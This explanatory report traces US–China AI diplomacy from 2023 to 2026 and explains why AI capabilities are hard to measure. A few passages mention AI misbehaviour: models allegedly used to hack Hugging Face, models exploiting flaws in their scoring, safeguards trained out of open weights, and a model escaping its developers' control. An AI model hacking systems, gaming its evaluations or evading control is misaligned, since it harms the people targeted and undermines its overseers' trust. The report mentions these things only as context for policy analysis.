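# Why the US–China AI talks are hard: measurement, shared risk and the lack of shared rules

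## What are the two countries talking about?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026, the two countries' presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. The two governments have no common rules for building, testing or using advanced AI.

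The talks are about AI models. A company makes a model by running enormous amounts of text, images and computer code through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. These numbers, called parameters or weights, hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has the files can copy them. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Models lose that status quickly. In February 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matched the top American model, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. R1 was a frontier model then but no longer is.

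### Why these two countries

American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their number a year earlier, according to a Stanford count reported by The Next Web (2026). Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, though this comparison leaves out government money, of which China spends a good deal. China publishes more AI research, collects more citations and patents, and installs more industrial robots. In an interview that Semafor reported after Trump's visit to China in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the negotiating for Trump, called the two countries the "AI superpowers" but added that America was the undisputed leader. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, and a rule that left out either one would leave a large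 part of the frontier untouched.

Much of the money buys *compute*, the computing work needed to train or run a model, or the chips that do that work. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2020 that training its GPT-3 model took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed. At that rate, one H200 would take about ten years to train GPT-3, and ten thousand would take about nine hours. Frontier models now take far more compute than GPT-3 did, which is why access to large numbers of chips matters so much.

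It is also why chips are a sore point between the two governments. *Export controls* are US rules that limit which countries and users can buy advanced chips, or get access to them or to certain models. The H200, for example, is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get, and only under licence, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In mid-November the US Commerce Department also moved against a workaround in which Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips in overseas data centres. When Xi visited Washington in September, one of his main requests was looser chip controls, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). But Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators who met in New York just before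 that visit kept the controls out of their AI talks.

### Closed American models, open Chinese ones

The two industries also release their models differently. Most leading American models are closed. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. This lets Anthropic watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a safeguard overnight or withdraw a model.

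Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*. The strongest is currently Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. Moonshot cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and it cannot detect when a user with enough hardware trains away the model's safeguards in private.

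Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the programmer's sense, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) says also requires the training data and code. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. So an American official can download and test an open-weight Chinese model but cannot see what went into it. A Chinese official cannot download and test Claude's weights.

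Open-weight models were not always a Chinese speciality. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, all four entries for 2023 are from Meta, an American company, or Mistral, a French one. Of the ten entries from January 2025 on, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The split between the two countries is only a tendency, since Amazon also has an open-weight model, Ergo, which trails Kimi by some months on Raschka's measure. But the split shows clearly in rankings. On the index that Mozilla used for September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

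For negotiators, this difference may matter as much as any gap in ability. Suppose the two governments agreed that a company must switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could comply within the hour. Moonshot could stop offering Kimi on its own servers, but every downloaded copy would keep running. A rule for open weights therefore has to apply before release, and it would mostly affect the current Chinese industry. It would also interfere with Chinese diplomacy. Roytburg reports that in July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none a major Western democracy, and pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI rather than depend on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

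Both sides have a real security argument. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the same meeting that OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer. His staff turned to closed American models for help with the defence, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both can be right, because a model that helps a defender understand an intrusion will generally help an intruder too, and nobody can release open weights to defenders only.

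Part of a closed model's ability can be copied through *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1, in January 2025. It trained smaller models on several hundred thousand worked answers written by R1, and they became much better at mathematics. The technique can also be used without the owner's consent. OpenAI said that same month that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. To the extent that this happens, some of a model's ability can leave the United States even if its weights stay on an American server.

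All these comparisons depend on *capability evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as finding software flaws. A tester might give a model a program with a known security hole and see whether it finds the hole and writes code to exploit it. Other tests measure general skill. The American research group METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mozilla puts that length at about twelve hours. Testing methods are also on the agenda, and Bessent expected the two sides to share them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

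### What talks can produce

"Talks" can refer to very different arrangements. The least demanding is an exchange of information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the following year the two governments agreed to install a direct line. It became known as the red telephone, though it was actually a teleprinter. Neither government gave up any weapons for it. The AI incident channel is also an exchange of information, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have already compared it to the red telephone.

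Governments can also take parallel steps, each for its own reasons and without a signed text. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships. He worried about who would control Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up, and hoped Moscow would reciprocate. Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads. This approach was fast, but neither side could inspect the other, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished the job. The two governments could take similar steps on AI. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep models out of the hands of "nonstate actors", and each government could tighten security at its own laboratories now, whatever the other does.

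A political pledge is a public promise without legal force. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. By 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the promise, but the pledge included no procedure for proving a violation and no penalty for one. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. So far, that understanding is also a political pledge.

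The most demanding arrangement is a binding agreement with verification, meaning that the parties agree on how each can check that the other is complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile plant in each country. The United States still left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that it banned.

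Some proposals treat these agreements as steps to take in order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then add a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, his last step. More formal agreements do not always have more effect. Bush and Gorbachev removed thousands of warheads without signing anything. The hacking pledge had the backing of two presidents, but its record was in dispute within three years.

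### Why this is hard

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks a deal need not be difficult. "This is like a one-page document," he said in September. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes him with evident doubt. That doubt is reasonable for three reasons.

What an AI model can do is hard to measure. An inspector in 1988 could count missiles, because a missile has a length, a range and a factory. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its files. Testers have to try it, and their results depend on the instructions, tools and time they give it. A good result proves that the model has an ability, but a poor one may only mean that the testers missed it. That makes it hard to write a limit in units that both sides would accept. The problem affects even the incident channel, which sets no limits. When the White House announced the channel in September,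 Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

The two countries share only some of the dangers. Terrorists with AI-designed germs, criminals who shut down a power grid, or a model that escapes its developers' control could hurt both Americans and Chinese, and officials cite these cases to explain why the talks exist. But each government also worries about the other's AI. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. To Beijing, that lead and the chip controls that protect it look like part of the problem. American politicians who want to limit the danger also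 disagree about whether talking helps. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supports a dialogue that could lead to some international agreement on the limits. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

The missile negotiators of 1987 could draw on arms agreements going back to 1972, with settled meanings for words like "launcher". The US and China have no comparable rules for AI, and their presidents disagree about whether there should be any. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI that stays under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global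 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The two sides have not settled what to call the subject either. The White House said in September that both had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's notice of the same agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

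## What have Washington and Beijing agreed since 2023?

The dispute over the name is the latest event in a short history of US–China talks on AI. Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents held five meetings that produced something to report about AI, and their officials held two known sessions on it, one in Geneva and one in New York. After each meeting, each government wrote its own *readout*, or public summary. The evidence for an agreement is strongest when both readouts include it.

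### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI, but they set no date or agenda. Xi also complained about American export controls, and Biden replied that he would keep blocking uses of American technology that undermined American security.

Officials met in Geneva six months later, on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. The North American department of China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese team. China's science ministry, industry ministry, state planning commission and internet regulator took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue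 After Trump Visit*.

The two teams came to discuss different things. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese diplomats objected to American pressure on their AI industry, including the chip controls. The American officials they were addressing could not have lifted those controls on their own authority, and Chhabra had worked on the controls himself. Afterwards Washington described the talks as "candid and constructive" and Beijing as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

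Analysts disagree about what went wrong. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, attributes the trouble to both delegations being made up of generalists, with neither including an institution that had both the ability to test frontier models and authority over them. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Chhabra and Center knew technology policy well and so were more technical than the Chinese diplomats, but testing models was not their job.

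Geopolitechs sees the Geneva meeting as "setting up the table", and the two governments later agreed to hold a second round, so the talks had not broken down. That round never took place. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and neither the channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the two governments staffed the talks. That seems to overestimate how much better staffing would have helped. According to Geopolitechs, the new administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks and much more interested in chips, so it might well have dropped a channel staffed by engineers too.

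On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. The statement does not mention AI, although worry about AI prompted it. It covers the decision to fire but not the warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform that decision, and it leaves out conventional weapons. A year and a half later, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, credits the Geneva session with producing it. If that is right, the session achieved more than either government's readout suggested at the time.

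### Beijing, May 2026

The next announcement came from China. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and on May 19 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (his statement is on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website). The White House had published its own fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier. Weeks after Guo spoke, according to Asia Society, Washington had still made no formal statement about the dialogue.

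For a while, the US government had not formally announced the dialogue, and American officials had described it only in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that some "could be" possible. He added that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor, but then said he wanted to have some. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most capable models from non-state actors. According to AI Safety in China, he also ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

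The agenda was just as loose, and the governments had not published an agreed list of topics. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the agenda might be broader than in 2024 and include AI's effect on jobs for young people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. Bessent had spoken of keeping models away from dangerous people.

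Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' wider accounts of the summit and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments use that phrase. The White House fact sheet bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and Chinese texts from September and November add respect. Beijing would have reason to add it if it thinks the chip controls treat China as an inferior.

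The doctrine also affects the AI talks, because Beijing treats them as part of it. Guo said in September that exchanges with the United States on AI were "integral to the vision" of strategic stability, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Geopolitechs noticed the same attitude in 2024, when China seemed to treat the Geneva meeting much as it had treated climate talks, as a way to support the whole relationship. This gives Beijing a reason to keep meeting even when the meetings produce little, but less reason to insist on results.

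### New York: AI joins the trade talks

By the end of the summer, the two governments still had to settle who would take part in the talks. On September 4, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, citing unnamed sources, that Bessent would lead for the United States. The sources expected Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington, to lead for China. The alternative was Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips. The two governments' senior science officials, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, might also attend.

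Chen's sources also said the Americans hoped to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans planned to complain about Chinese companies distilling American models, and worried that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said they also doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

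Some of this groundwork was unofficial. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. He co-chairs a *Track II dialogue*, a series of talks between experts from the two countries who have no authority to speak for their governments. Such talks let a government find out how the other side will react to a proposal before officially making it.

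The officials met in New York on the weekend of September 19, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) quotes Bessent's assessment in its headline. On September 24, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On AI, he said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism, without saying what they had discussed or naming any technical official.

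The new talks are being counted as the "first", although China's Foreign Ministry had already used that word for the 2024 talks in Geneva. Responsibility for the talks has since changed in both capitals.

Putting the trade teams in charge has advantages. They had held seven rounds of talks before they took on AI, while the Geneva channel met only once. A Fudan University analysis written before the AI talks began describes the trade channel as comparatively frequent and stable, and treats the move as a practical choice. Bessent also has more authority from Trump to negotiate than Chhabra or Center had from Biden. Whoever agrees to an incident channel has to persuade the rest of the government to build it, which is easier for a treasury secretary whom the president has put in charge of relations with China.

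The Treasury is less suited to talks on technical subjects. Asia Society points out that it has never had a major role in AI policy in Washington and that Bessent's staff is small. The government's largest group of model testers is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

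Other American agencies have relevant expertise, but none of them reports to Bessent. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency knows the most about hacking, but including a spy agency in talks with China would be awkward. The State Department has an arms-control bureau. The Office of the National Cyber Director has been trying to take the lead on frontier models at home, although its expertise is in defending networks.

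He Lifeng has a similar problem. The internet regulator clears generative AI services before they open to the public, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the planning commission handles data centres. The police, the security ministry and the army have their own interests. China's Commerce Ministry can take part in talks but cannot make these bodies act together. China also has no close match for CAISI. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. If the two governments wanted their testers to compare results, Washington could name an agency, but Beijing would first have to choose one of several institutes and give it official standing.

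Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that in both countries the people who understand the models are not the people with power. The gap is a convincing explanation of why an agreement would be hard to carry out, but a less convincing one of why there are so few agreements. Biden and Xi did not need model testers to agree on the Lima sentence, only the will to do so.

Another risk of using the trade channel is that a trade dispute could stall the AI talks, because the same few people now handle both tariffs and AI. AsiaOne reports that the fate of the tariff truce will probably depend on the presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December. If the truce fails, Bessent and He will have to deal with a trade fight, and no one has announced separate staff to keep the AI dialogue going. Fudan University expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters, including export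 controls. That had not happened by September, at least according to Stanciuc's report that the negotiators in New York left chip controls out of their AI discussion.

### Washington: one agreement, two names

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from Wednesday, September 23, to Friday, September 25. On Thursday he suggested to Trump that they continue the dialogue and work together to prevent people from misusing AI. Late on Friday the White House published its version of the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

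| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name and one preposition, the two passages match almost word for word, so officials very probably drafted them together. The September outcome is the best documented of the agreements reached under Trump, because both governments put the dialogue and the channel in writing within about a day of each other. But the passages are thin. They don't include Xi's suggestion about guarding together against misuse, or say who will take part in the dialogue or what the two sides must do after exchanging views. CBS News'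 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but concludes that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

Trump, who had posted on social media that he disliked the term "AI," proposed the new name, "super intelligence." If Xi agreed to use it, as the White House said and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, his government has not adopted it. The State Council wrote "AI" on September 26, and Guo said "AI" two days later.

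The change has gone further in Washington. The menu of Trump's priorities on the September fact sheet's web page includes "Lead the World in AI". On the page for the White House's November 19 release, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), the same item is "Lead the World in SI". A link further down the menu still leads to AI.gov.

The name could cause confusion because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers use it for a machine that is far better than people at nearly every mental task, and many of them think no such machine exists yet. Trump uses it for all AI. An American reader could therefore take the SI dialogue to be about dangerous future systems, while a Chinese reader of the matching text would think of any AI, including a chatbot or a drone. This does little harm while the two governments are only exchanging views. But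 if they ever write a limit or a duty into a shared text, they will have to decide which systems it covers.

They also disagree about how large a role the dialogue should play. When asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua. China had taken the same position in Geneva, and the Biden administration had declined to endorse it.

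### Shenzhen, and the missing November session

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19 in Shenzhen, China, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

Bessent, who travelled with Trump, described the result to CNBC on November 20. AsiaOne quotes him stating the military understanding in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, and Bessent did not define "major". All three are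 looser in one respect than the sentence from Lima, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human *control*, because a human can be *involved* in a decision by glancing at a screen and pressing a button.

The Chinese account, a report by the state news agency titled *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no military understanding. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also applies to civilian AI, but weaker because it is only something Xi said the countries should do. The report says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but it does not use those words about AI. Xi uses the name artificial intelligence in the report,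 while Trump calls for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

Bessent could still be right, since readouts leave things out and the presidents may well have agreed on the point aloud. A rule that machines should not start wars alone is also consistent with Xi's wish for human control. But the Lima agreement was at least published in writing. The public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's description on television, so anyone who later wanted to hold China to it would have no Chinese text to quote.

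BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim that deserves more caution. It reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into a definition. No official text or major news agency appears to have confirmed the phrase. It is absent from Xiong's report and from the Reuters story AsiaOne carried about Bessent's interview, although an agreement on guardrails would have been bigger news than most of what is in either. Even if Trump did use these words, he was describing a shared opinion rather than an agreement on specific limits.

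Neither government appears to have published any record of a separate session for the exchange they had both scheduled for November. Xiong's report from Shenzhen mentions none, and Bessent did not describe one when he listed the results of the trip. Both governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. Bessent's remark that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue supports this reading, and the date, November 19, fits the Chinese wording and roughly fits the American. Officials may also have met alongside the summit without announcing it, or the session may have been postponed. The timetable had been uncertain before. In early September, when Chen's sources expected talks in the middle of the month, a Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October". New York is the only working session on AI that the two governments are publicly known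 to have held since Geneva.

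## Why is it hard to measure what an AI model can do?

Bessent expected the two governments to share testing methods. If they do, their officials will work with numbers quite unlike those in earlier arms agreements. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. An inspector could choose a missile at a base and count the objects under its nose cone. Some of the counting rules were arbitrary, such as counting a bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, but anyone who applied the rules got the same total.

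Testers infer a model's abilities from how it does on a set of tasks, and the result has no natural unit to count. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a maths test as an example. Suppose your chance of outscoring a friend rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. On a common statistical scale those are equal steps, but it would be odd to say you had gained one unit of mathematical ability and then another. A limit on a model's ability to hack would therefore have to name a particular test and a score on it.

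### From a set of tasks to a claim about the world

To run a capability evaluation, a tester chooses tasks, gets the model to do its best on them, scores the attempts, and infers what the model could do outside the test. Each step can produce misleading results. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is a good example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

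METR tests models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. A different choice of tasks can greatly change the result. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether a model can exploit security flaws, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A model may also have seen a test's tasks or answers in its training data, a problem called contamination. On an exploit test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch by the software company noze.

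The usual defence is to keep the tasks secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, the organisers report the best scores only on puzzles they have held back. Secrecy would be awkward between rival governments, because China would have little reason to trust a score on tasks it had never seen, and if the US shared the tasks, they would no longer be secret.

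The next step is *elicitation*, in which testers use prompts, tools, time and further training to bring out a model's best performance. METR's staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds it results, and adjust it on a small practice set of tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. This takes a day in theory, but at least one or two weeks in practice because equipment breaks and faulty tasks need fixing.

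Scoring requires people to check the runs for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

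The least reliable part of this measurement is t, the time a task takes a human professional. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if those times were all too high or too low by about as much as one professional differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The twelve hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, so METR's trend is more reliable than its estimate for any single model.

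Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

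Testers must then infer what a model could do outside the test, which is probably the weakest step. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that a "two-hour task" means one that a new hire with no background could finish in two hours. Epoch AI, an American research group, instead tested models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and research planning. The best models averaged 65% on its marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Epoch AI tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

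Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, he says, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it compares an extrapolation with a company's estimate, but Epoch AI's results point the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concludes that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

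### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by making moves. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average person in the foundation's trials would score 48% on the public games.

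OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test's games. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model itself.

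The foundation now publishes results from both kinds of set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one, which was also cheaper to run. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. In November, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to foundation figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

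The two set-ups serve different purposes. The foundation wants to compare companies' models through the same plain interface, and it thinks a truly general AI should cope with that interface. OpenAI wants a test to match the way people use its models. For a safety limit, the adapted score is the better guide, because a criminal would use whatever works. But it is harder for an outsider to measure correctly, because the adapted set-up relies on features that OpenAI designed and preserves reasoning that the foundation's own testers cannot read. A Chinese tester who examined GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's advice could report 70% in good faith, and an American tester could underrate an unfamiliar Chinese model in the same way.

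For this reason, testers treat a score as a lower bound on ability. The bound applies only to the tasks in the test, and it doesn't hold if the model cheated or had already seen the answers. So a score can understate what a model could do with better tools and still overstate how well it would do at real work.

### FrontierMath: a threshold that expires

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, had 48 problems when Epoch AI ran the tests described here. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.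 Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them or show further progress. This often happens a little below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard set of test images, are wrong or ambiguous. Clark considers the coding benchmark SWE-Bench effectively saturated at 93.9%. Near that level, a higher score may only mean that the model agrees with the test's errors.

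Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. New START, a fast treaty, took longer than that, with about a year of negotiation and another ten months before it entered into force. Suppose negotiators had decided in July 2025 that any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4 needed special controls, when such a score would have seemed far off. On New START's timetable, the rule would take effect in May 2027, eight months after Astra solved nearly all of the test. OpenAI's best official score on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

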